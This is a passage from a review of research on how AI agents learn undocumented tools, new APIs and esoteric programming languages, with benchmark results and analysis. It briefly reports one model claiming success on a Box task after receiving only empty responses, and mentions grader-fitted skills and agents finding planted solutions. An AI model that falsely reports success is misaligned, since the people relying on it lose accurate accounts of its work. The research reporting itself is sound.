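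In one of these tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise research files into a hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called Collections, received empty responses and still reported success. With documentation, it created the hub, found the files, added them and checked the contents.

The Hub tasks also had more room for improvement. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 on them and 73.1 on the other Box tasks. That does not explain the whole difference, because documentation recovered about 41% of the missing points on Hub tasks and 13% on the others. But there were only 13 Hub tasks, and they may differ from the rest in ways other than age. The contrast was clear in four of the nine models, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more on the older parts of Box.

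Pysklo and colleagues also found that unneeded documentation can hurt performance. On Linear tasks, five models had clearly lower partial-credit scores with documentation for all four services than with none. GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.9 points. The relevant documentation alone had little effect on Linear scores on average, so the other three services' documentation probably caused the drop. However, the share of Linear tasks that agents completed rose by 4.1 points when they had all four services' documentation. The extra material seems to have hurt mainly on tasks with many requirements, which count for more in the partial-credit score.

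### A new programming language from its manual

A programming language is harder to learn from documentation than a single API, because a model can make a mistake on almost any line. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* with Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei first released in June 2024. They translated 155 short problems from HumanEval, a Python benchmark, into Cangjie and tested three models on them in four setups.

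In the first setup, the model had no documentation. In the second, it wrote one search query and received matching passages from the official manual. In the third, it could search up to five times. In the fourth, the model worked as an agent for up to 15 turns and could search the manual, browse its table of contents, look up types, run code, and submit solutions to a set of public tests. A separate set of hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

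| Model | No documentation | One search | Up to five searches | Agent that can run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

The first column shows that the language was almost entirely unfamiliar to two of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently knew some Cangjie already, so its results are weaker evidence of learning. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, a single search of the manual accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

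Shen and colleagues tested which of the agent's abilities mattered by removing them one at a time from the Qwen3-Max version. Without the ability to run and submit code, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, about the same as the model reached with five searches. Better ways of reading the manual therefore gained almost nothing over repeated searching unless the model could also test what it had read. Removing only the search function also cut accuracy to 53.5%, so reading still mattered. The experiment does not isolate the value of error messages, because removing code execution also took away the public tests and the chance to keep revising until a solution passed them.

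The pattern was different for fixing bugs, which was tested with 32 further problems that each gave the model a Cangjie program containing one error. Without documentation, the three models repaired between 56% and 66% of these programs, and a single search improved none of those results. An almost correct program is a long usage example that contains most of the syntax needed for the repair. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max solved none of the 165 problems that asked them to translate Java into Cangjie, where they had no such example.

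### Following every rule in a document

Official manuals are written for human programmers who can experiment, but a model sometimes has to get everything right from the text alone. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University, February 2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of documents. Specialists invented the material, altered real material, or chose obscure or very recent sources. About a quarter of the tasks require carrying out procedures from texts such as product manuals and software documentation. Others concern fictional laws, new game rules or laws that the model must infer from data. The model receives all the information it needs, about 10,000 tokens on average, and has no tools.

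Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and an answer counts as a solution only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. It also did best of the ten models in the original paper, solving 23.7% of the tasks, compared with an average of 17.2%. It solved 23.8% of the tasks about procedures. When Dou and colleagues withheld the documents, less than 1% of the tasks were solved, so the tasks do depend on new information.

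One task uses the documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demands that the model skip the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused and offered an alternative, but it left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, a call that the documentation describes as legally required, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

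All-or-nothing scoring makes a typical answer look worse than it is. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 again at a lower reasoning setting. It met 76.0% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with that probability, it would have solved about 1% of tasks with 16 or 17 criteria, since 0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01. Its errors were therefore concentrated in some of the tasks. The strict measure is appropriate for a procedure in which any omission is dangerous, but too harsh for a draft that someone will check.

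GPT-5.1's grading also contains some errors. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of its judgements and found that more than 90% were correct. An error rate close to 10% would be large compared with the gaps of a few points between most of the models.

Zhong and colleagues found 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by exactly one criterion. In about three quarters of these, the model missed a local rule rather than a fact. In their example, a document on event logs requires the exact label `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever an event number is missing. A model may notice the gap and describe it correctly but leave out the label. Nearly all such rules have a source in the document, but the user's question contains no hint of most of them. That may be why even the best of twelve existing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried for searching, reorganising or checking raised the solving rate by less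 than one point.

In the paper's own method, the model lists the rules in the document that apply to the task, writes an answer, checks it against the list, and repairs any violations. It never sees the grading criteria. The method raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.14% to 19.42%. Two controls suggest that the gains came from the lists themselves. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation brought no improvement, and lists taken from other tasks lowered the score below that of a direct answer.

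The lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the grading criteria that Zhong and colleagues held back. GPT-5.1 could therefore find almost all the rules when asked to, but often failed to look for them or apply them while answering. More documentation would not have helped, because GPT-5.1 already had all the information, unlike in *NovelAPIBench*, where a model could do nothing without the name of an API.

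The 28.14% from July 2026 is the highest score in either paper, but GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The late-2025 scores are therefore not a limit on what current models can learn from a document. Newer models can appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which supplies the results on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. The late-2025 scores also show why evaluators should report both the share of criteria met and the share of tasks solved.

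### Skills

Developers increasingly give agents written procedures as skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, usually called `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The file begins with a name and a short description. A harness typically puts only these into the context at the start, and the agent opens the full instructions when the description fits its task. This lets an agent have many skills available while using little of its context. As with tool search, though, the agent may overlook a useful skill if its description is vague.

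API documentation mainly covers how to call a tool, while a skill can also cover what the output means. A skill for restoring old British cars, for instance, could include a note that their handbooks use imperial gallons. For the structural analysis program, a skill could give the permitted sag for each type of building and the steps for checking a result against it. It could also include a tested script for the check, so the agent would not have to write one each time.

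The natural way to measure the value of a skill is a paired test, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without it, several times each. The simplest result is the difference between the two pass rates, p_with and p_without. Evaluators can also calculate the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the skill achieved:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

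A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both 10 percentage points, but g is 0.125 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An average of either measure can hide tasks on which the skill lowered performance, so evaluators should also look at each task separately.

A paired test can still give misleading results. If the author of a skill has seen the test tasks, the instructions may include details that satisfy the grader but would be useless on other tasks. A skill also lengthens the context, which can change an agent's behaviour whatever the text contains; giving the agent an irrelevant text of the same length would control for this. The record of each run should also show whether the agent opened the skill, because a score may fail to improve only because the agent never read it.

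Even a correct procedure can make an agent perform worse. If a skill prescribes an elaborate method for a problem that ten lines of code would solve, the agent may use up its time on the method or get stuck in software it cannot debug. The skill's author can reduce this risk by specifying when the procedure applies and including a simpler alternative. Length is another risk. In *NovelAPIBench*, adding descriptions and source code to signatures and examples gained only 1.9 points, and in *Agent-Diff* unnecessary documentation lowered some scores. Neither experiment tested skills, but both suggest leaving out what the model already knows or can easily infer.

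Models can write skills too, but a skill can contain only what its author knew, read or discovered. The rule lists that GPT-5.1 wrote for CL-bench worked because every rule was already in the document. A model that writes a skill for an unfamiliar tool from memory has no document to draw on, and agents that follow the skill will repeat any mistake in it. It is better for the model to write the skill after using the tool successfully, when it can record the calls that worked and include helper code that weaker agents can run.

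## Learning a tool by trying it

A model can learn an undocumented tool by calling it and reading the results. Suppose a schema gives only a function's name, `fn_32e7`. A call without arguments returns an error asking for one string. The model passes the word "log" and receives a list of files. The function may have listed a folder called "log" or searched for files that contain the word. Passing a nonsense word would show which, because a search would return an empty list and a folder listing would return an error. To learn the tool, the model repeatedly guesses what it does, chooses a call whose result depends on whether the guess is right, and drops the guess if the result contradicts it.

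Models can go wrong at each step. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), Geng had models work out hidden programs and equations from their behaviour. Some models assumed knowledge of the system that they lacked, and some ignored observations they had already received. Both problems eased when the models could choose their own tests. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer planted ready-made solutions in agents' working environments. Agents found them in about 80% of runs on Terminal-Bench but used them in only 37% to 50%. Some agents may have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, so the gap probably overstates how often agents overlook what they find.

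*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separated finding out the rules from using them. It contains 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them. When it was given a brief description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it beat 69. Nearly all of its difficulty therefore lay in finding the rules. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, beat 50 without the description. Results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with unstated rules, also suggest that models have more trouble finding rules than using them. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), once players had recognised a level's main mechanisms, models with harnesses took 49 further actions on average to finish it, and people took 95.

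### Twenty-eight tools with scrambled names

The most detailed test of this kind with tools is *ScrambleToolBench*, which Toh, Majumder and colleagues published in August 2026. It simulates a computer with 28 tools for system administration, such as listing a folder, reading a file, looking up an internet address and decoding text. At the start of each episode, it replaces every tool's name with a random one like `fn_3d8a`, and also replaces the names of parameters and output fields and the words that signal success and failure. The agent sees only the list of tool names. If it calls a tool with the wrong arguments, the error gives the number of parameters, their substitute names and their types.

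An episode has five tasks, such as finding a backup script among the scheduled jobs and extracting its log file. Each task needs four tools, and the agent has up to 100 actions to complete it. What the agent learns in one task stays in its context for the next. The commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their plain names.

The researchers then added three complications, first separately and then together. In one, seven of the 28 names change places between tasks. In another, each valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message. In the third, the agent must finish some tasks within ten actions of a certain call or start again with new values. Fifteen models attempted 20 episodes under each condition, and the table shows the share of episodes in which they solved all five tasks.

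| Condition | Mean of 15 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled names | 32% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled, names move | 23% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Scrambled, random failures | 26% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled, time limits | 19% | 5% | 80% | 70% |
| Scrambled, all three | 3% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Completion rates with scrambled names varied widely around the 32% average. Nine models completed 10% of episodes or fewer, three completed between 45% and 60%, and three (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) completed them all. Scrambled names alone therefore did not stop the best models of mid-2026 from finishing, but they did make the work longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 25 actions to finish an episode with plain names, which is the minimum, and 81 with scrambled names. Sonnet 5 took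 116 with scrambled names.

GPT-5.4's fall from 100% to 10% also has more than one possible cause. It still solved two of the five tasks on average, and it ended every failed episode itself instead of running out of actions. At a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the scrambled episodes and quit the rest, but at the high setting it completed them all. GPT-5.4 may therefore have given up on a problem it could have solved. A harness that prevented the model from ending an episode early would help show whether it had.

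The 3% for all three complications is low partly because the scoring requires five successes in a row. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 81% of the individual tasks in that condition but completed only 25% of the episodes. The complications also lowered the completion rate more together than their separate effects would suggest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiplying the three separate rates gives 72%, but the actual result was 20%. One likely reason is that an agent looking for a moved tool can easily use up the ten actions that the time limit allows. When the harness kept a table of tools and procedures that the model could update, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10 of 20 episodes, up from 4.

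### Tracing a name that has moved

When tools exchange names, an agent that has kept track of the old names can often find a missing tool without searching for it. Suppose it has learned that `fn_a` reads files, `fn_b` looks up internet addresses and `fn_c` lists running programs. Then file reading moves to `fn_b`, address lookup to `fn_c` and the program list to `fn_a`, while the other 25 names stay as they were. The agent now needs to read a file.

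1. It calls `fn_a` and gets a list of programs. That list used to be at `fn_c`, so something else must be there now.
2. It calls `fn_c` and gets an address lookup, which used to be at `fn_b`.
3. It calls `fn_b`, which reads the file.

Each call uses the original name of the function that the previous call ran, so the chain has to end at the missing function. After the first call failed, tracing the chain took two more calls. Trying the remaining 27 names in random order would take 14 more calls on average.

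If k names rotate, tracing takes k − 1 extra calls. With M names in total, blind search takes M/2 extra calls on average, regardless of k. For M = 28:

| Names that rotate (k) | Extra calls by tracing | Average extra calls by blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 7 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 28 | 27 | 14 |

The saving disappears at 15 names, and beyond that tracing is slower. It also disappears if all 28 names are shuffled at random. The cycle that contains a given name is then equally likely to have any length from 1 to 28, so tracing takes 13.5 extra calls on average. Blind search takes an average of 14 extra calls when the tool has moved, which happens 27 times out of 28, so its overall average is also 13.5. Tracing therefore saves calls only when most names have stayed in place, which the agent cannot know in advance.

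In the benchmark k is 7, so tracing would take 6 extra calls if any of the four tools a task needs has moved. The chance of that is 71%, so tracing would add about 4.25 calls per task on average. After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 more actions than the minimum of five, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9 more. Toh and colleagues report these as 5.6 and 7.5 times the average number of extra calls that tracing would take.

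Those ratios overstate the actions needed for recovery, because the models also needed extra actions when no names moved. Subtracting those leaves 18.8 actions for Gemini and 20.6 for Sonnet, or 4.4 and 4.8 times as many as tracing needs. On average one of the four tools has moved, so an agent with complete notes would need roughly 14 extra actions to search blindly, and neither model did better than that.

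The models' next calls provide more direct evidence. After discovering that a name had changed, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Sonnet's difference is real but small, and it was no larger at the high reasoning setting than at the low one.

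So these agents seldom traced the chain. Toh and colleagues also describe a gap in agents' reasoning, but their experiment supports that claim less well. Nobody told the agents that names had only changed places. Tracing would have saved about eight calls per search from a budget of 100 per task, and saving calls did not raise the score. Sonnet completed every episode with moving names despite its wasteful searches.

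The agents' notes were also incomplete. By the end of the first task, the agents had learned about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. If the seven moved names were a random selection, an agent that knew the missing tool would also have known the other six tools in the cycle only 13% to 18% of the time. Otherwise, the chain would have broken off partway. A wider search at that stage also finds tools that later tasks will need.

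A better test would tell some agents that names had been swapped and give others a much smaller budget. If agents then traced the chain, they had lacked the idea or the incentive, not the ability. Varying k would show whether they trace it only when doing so is worthwhile.

Newer models still do somewhat worse when rules change without notice. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose among four actions in settings such as finance and cybersecurity, where a hidden rule determined which action was best. The models could not buy information, but they could test as many invented cases as they liked. Partway through, the benchmark replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by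 6.2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. Leaving past cases and their results in the context raised the average by 9.4 points. On this evidence, collecting the right information is at least as big a problem as noticing that old information is out of date. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most tests but came third, so more testing did not guarantee a higher score.

### Keeping a record of what tools do

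An agent loses what it learns by trial when its context ends, unless the harness saves it. One way to save it is to write the missing documentation. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called ToolObserver. An agent attempts a task with whatever documentation exists, then a second model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tool descriptions. This repeats until the descriptions stop changing, which took fewer than four rounds on average.

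In the first of three environments, each problem came with two to four simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon. The researchers scrambled the function names and removed the documentation. GPT-5 solved 80% of these problems with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool in isolation before the task. In another version, the functions kept their real descriptions but not their parameters. GPT-5 initially solved none of these problems because it kept calling the functions without arguments. It solved 86% with ToolObserver and 95% with perfect documentation.

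The other two environments used tools whose behaviour is hard to describe. In one, the agent played chess by choosing which of several chess programs should suggest each move. When each program specialised in a phase of the game, GPT-5 picked the best one 23.5% of the time at first, 40.1% after ToolObserver had written descriptions and 64.4% with perfect descriptions. When the three programs differed only in strength, ToolObserver's descriptions raised the rate from 24.9% to 29.1%. That is below the one-third expected from random choice, although GPT-5's games improved. Perfect descriptions raised the rate to 100%. A single move from a strong program may look much like one from a weaker program, so the agent had little to learn from.

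In the last environment, the agent answered difficult questions using search tools that each covered a different subject area. ToolObserver raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it reached with perfect descriptions. GPT-5-mini hardly improved, from 3.1% to 3.2%. In the chess and search environments, the second model also saw correct answers or results from training examples while it wrote the descriptions, feedback that an agent facing a new tool in real work would often lack.

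In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept the raw results of trial calls instead of writing descriptions. Their tools had ordinary names, descriptions and schemas, which did not show what a call returns. Before any task, the model tried the tools in 80 practice sessions in an isolated copy of the environment, and the software saved each call with its response. At each step of a task, the harness added at most three relevant responses to the context.

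On 800 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75% and used 9% more tokens, including those used for practice. Three repeat runs with new practice records raised it by an average of 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.4). GLM-5.3 gained 4.5 points and Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.6. DeepSeek's gain is a net figure, since it solved 121 tasks only with the records and 58 only without them.

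Showing DeepSeek the practice calls without their responses did not help. Accurate summaries of the responses worked as well as the raw text, but a model had to produce them in an extra step. Calling functions at random, without goals, still produced 83% of the gain. Broad coverage therefore mattered more than clever experiments, at least for tools that already had descriptions.

EasyTool, which condenses existing documentation and never calls the tools, reached 48.4%. The difference from *Lightweight Tool Probing* was not statistically significant, but EasyTool used about twice as many tokens as plain tool calling. When reasonable documentation exists, trying the tools may mainly be a way to reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens. If documentation is missing, as in parts of *OpaqueToolsBench*, EasyTool has nothing to condense, and an agent has to experiment.

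Records of trial calls also lose their value once a model knows the tools. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on successful runs that had used the records. Without any records, these models did better than matching models trained on ordinary runs. Giving them records lowered accuracy for three of the four by 3 to 5 points, much as unneeded documentation hurt some agents in *Agent-Diff*.

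### Long chains of unfamiliar steps

In a longer task, an agent must learn each tool and also carry results from one to the next. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room puzzles, each with 5 to 25 connected tools and objects. The agent inspects them for clues, works out which output belongs in which input, and calls real functions that decrypt text, open archives or find the shortest path through a network. Some tools appear only after the agent solves an earlier step. A failed call returns feedback on which parameters were right.

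Sixteen models and a group of human participants attempted the puzzles under the same conditions. These are the success rates of the three models that went on to the longest puzzles:

| Steps in the puzzle | Humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| 15 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 13.3% |

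Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability to chain results declines faster than the chains lengthen. That is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro but apparently not of Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would solve 90% of the 5-step puzzles and 60% of the 25-step ones (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90 and 0.98^25 ≈ 0.60), which matches Opus's results. Gemini's equivalent rate per step falls from about 98% on the 5-step puzzles to 92% on the 25-step ones. These estimates are rough because agents can retry a step and each model attempted only 30 of the longest puzzles, once each.

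Most of the errors were in keeping track of results. On 20-step puzzles, even Opus made 17% of the calls that depended on earlier outputs before it had all the inputs, and the weakest model on this measure made 45% of them too early. Opus and Gemini took the arguments for these calls from the correct earlier outputs only about half the time.

*AgentEscapeBench* tests discovery less than its setting suggests, because its tools keep plain names such as `zip_unzip_file`, and inspecting a tool reveals its purpose, its parameters and often which tool supplies its input. It mainly tests whether models can keep track of values, which was also the difficulty in FuncBenchGen, where models could call unfamiliar, invented functions correctly but lost track of values. A model could do well on either benchmark and badly on *ScrambleToolBench*, or the reverse. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every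 scrambled episode in *ScrambleToolBench* but solved only 4 of the 30 longest puzzles in *AgentEscapeBench*.

### How far scrambled tools resemble undocumented software

Undocumented software usually contains more clues about how it works than a scrambled tool does. A company's internal program may have no manual, but its commands probably have meaningful names, and it may print a help page or come with source code. Agents use these clues. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) gave agents time to explore an environment before they received any tasks. They typically listed its contents, then asked for help pages and tried different input formats to learn the interface. Scrambling removes most of these clues, so a model that fails with scrambled names may still manage an ordinary undocumented program.

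The clues in real software can also be wrong. An outdated description may lead a model to the wrong tool or argument, whereas random names give it no false ideas. Descriptions strongly influence which tool a model chooses. When *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared servers that offered equivalent tools, models chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. An agent might therefore do well on *ScrambleToolBench* and still trust a misleading description for too long.

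In other respects the benchmark is easier than real software. All 28 tools only read or convert information, so a wrong guess uses up one action but does no damage. Trying an unknown command on a live system could delete files or send a payment. *Lightweight Tool Probing* avoids this risk by using a practice copy that the software can reset, but many commercial services have no such copy. The benchmark's error messages are also unusually detailed, since one bad call reveals every parameter and its type. A real program may return only an error code, or accept a wrong value and produce a wrong result.

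The moving names are the least realistic part. When a software update renames a function, the old name normally stops working and causes an error. It rarely starts running a different existing function. The results for moving names are therefore weak evidence of how agents cope with ordinary updates. The changed signatures in *NovelAPIBench* are a closer match.

The scrambled tools also do familiar things. A model that has seen thousands of process lists and folder listings can recognise one whatever the tool is called, so it can tell when it has guessed correctly. With a specialised program, such as one for structural analysis, the model may not know what a correct result looks like, so a call that runs without errors would not confirm its guess.

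## Unfamiliar programming languages, tested with and without tools

People design esoteric programming languages as puzzles, jokes or experiments, with little thought of practical use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested language models on 80 short problems in five of these languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) gave agents the same problems in four of the languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

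### The March test

Brainfuck's eight commands move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the cell it points to. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables. A Shakespeare program is a play whose characters hold numbers and change them through dialogue.

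The problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. An easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, and a very hard one might ask for the last person left when every k-th person in a circle drops out. Each problem has six test cases, and a program must print exactly the right output for all six.

With only the documentation in their prompts, models solved between 0% and 6.2% of the problems in each language. Adding three solved examples raised the average by less than a percentage point. Letting a model revise its program after seeing the test results helped somewhat more, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% on Befunge-98 this way. Models solved only problems in the easy tier, and none in Whitespace.

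It is unclear which models earned these scores. An earlier version of the paper lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 where the current version lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, yet all 25 scores for each of the three are the same in both. New models are very unlikely to reproduce the old scores exactly, so the March figures for GPT-5.4 may belong to GPT-5.2.

The earlier version also tested two agents that could run code. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the problems in Brainfuck, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 12.5%. Codex usually solved problems that process text one character at a time but consistently failed those that involve reading or printing decimal numbers. Access to an interpreter, the program that runs code in a given language, was therefore not enough for either agent to solve most of the problems.

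### What changed in June

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | All five | All but Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow |
| Models | GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| Harness | Plain requests to each model | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode |
| Problems | Each one separately | One session of 80 in a fixed order, with all files kept |
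| Running code | Test software ran each program on the six graded tests | Agents ran any program on their own inputs, without limit |
| Attempts | One, or a first program and up to five revisions | Three submissions |
| Feedback on graded tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | How many tests passed |
| Other programming languages | None | Python and others |
| Instructions | Full documentation; output only code | Short reference card; test thoroughly and change approach after a failure |
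| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, with unlimited turns |
| Randomness setting | Low | The harness's default |
| Limit on a program's run | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |
| Repeats | One run | Three sessions, with the first as the main result |

Most of these changes helped the agents, but the change in feedback did not. In March, a model revising its program could see the exact inputs and outputs it would be graded on, but in June it had to invent its own tests. The interpreters may also have differed, because a sample Shakespeare solution in the March paper contains the line "You are 72", which the June reference card lists as invalid.

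These are the shares of problems that each agent solved in June:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
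| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Across the three sessions, the number of problems each agent solved in any language varied by no more than two out of 80. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode, each lost one or two problems per language, so the choice of harness mattered little here. The model identifier recorded for Kimi K2.5's row is `kimi-k2-thinking`, which looks like the name of an older model.

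Whitespace went from the only language with no solutions in March to the easiest of the four in June. In March, a model had to write a long string of invisible characters directly in its reply, and models tended to add visible text, which made the program invalid. Three of the scored Whitespace problems apparently also served as the solved examples in the prompt, yet no model got credit for them. In June, agents could have a script write the characters to a file. Before attempting the first problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 84 lines of code that turned readable instructions into spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to the Sharma and colleagues project page, the agents solved Whitespace without such a generator, but the paper's record of the files contradicts this. The March score of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether models could learn the language's rules.

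### Where GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score came from

GPT-5.4 attempted the Brainfuck problems under five setups:

| Setup | Solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five revisions with feedback | 5 |
| Agent that had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent that could write a program to generate Brainfuck | 79 |

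The increase from 5 to 29 combines the effects of nearly all the differences between the two protocols, and possibly of a newer model. The agent could keep notes, reuse earlier solutions and work on a problem for any length of time. Neither study shows how much each of these contributed.

The largest step, from 29 to 79, came from what Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The agent wrote a program in an ordinary language, usually Python, whose output was the Brainfuck program. No prompt suggested this. The following Python code is a very small generator of the same kind:

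```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0

    def go(self, cell):               # move the pointer to a cell
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def add(self, source, target):    # add source to target, emptying source
        self.go(source)
        self.code += "[-"
        self.go(target)
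        self.code += "+"
        self.go(source)
        self.code += "]"

PRICE, TAX, TOTAL = 0, 1, 5
bf = BF()
bf.add(PRICE, TOTAL)
bf.add(TAX, TOTAL)
print(bf.code)
```

It prints this Brainfuck program, which adds the numbers in cells 0 and 1 to the number in cell 5:

```
[->>>>>+<<<<<]>[->>>>+<<<<]
```

Each `>` or `<` moves the pointer by one cell, and the brackets mark a loop that runs until the current cell is zero. Anyone writing this by hand has to count the arrows. If one run in a loop is an arrow short, the pointer no longer returns to its starting cell, and the program may crash or silently change the wrong cells. To move the total to cell 6, a person would have to correct four runs of arrows by hand, but would change only one number in the generator. The generator also lets the author refer to cells by name and use the same tested `add` function everywhere.

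Real solutions need far more of this bookkeeping. A Brainfuck cell can only hold a number from 0 to 255, but one of the tests for the addition problem is 999 + 1, and others involve negative numbers. A program has to read each number digit by digit, store the digits in separate cells, carry between them, keep track of the sign and print the result as text. Opus 4.6's first program for this problem was 1,884 characters long and failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that handles decimal digits and signs, and used it to generate a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems. Decimal numbers had also caused Codex to fail in the earlier test.

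Generators written in JavaScript and Rust also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus solved 64 with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, compared with 27 when it wrote Brainfuck directly.

The comparison of 29 with 79 is flawed. Removing the command line stopped agents from using generators, but it also stopped them from writing scripts for other purposes, such as working out the right answers to their own tests. This may explain some of the 50-problem difference. A fairer comparison would let agents write test scripts in Python but prevent those scripts from producing Brainfuck. Still, test scripts probably don't account for most of the gap, because an agent that has to write 24,500 characters correctly without a generator is at an obvious disadvantage.

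### Advice, helper code and more test runs

If the strong agents' advantage was an idea, weaker agents should be able to learn it from a written description. Sharma and colleagues tested this with three weaker agents. One version of the prompt contained advice drawn from Opus 4.6's session: write a Python generator, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable functions, and fix the generator instead of its output. A second version added a folder of helper code, which contained no solutions to any of the problems.

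| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

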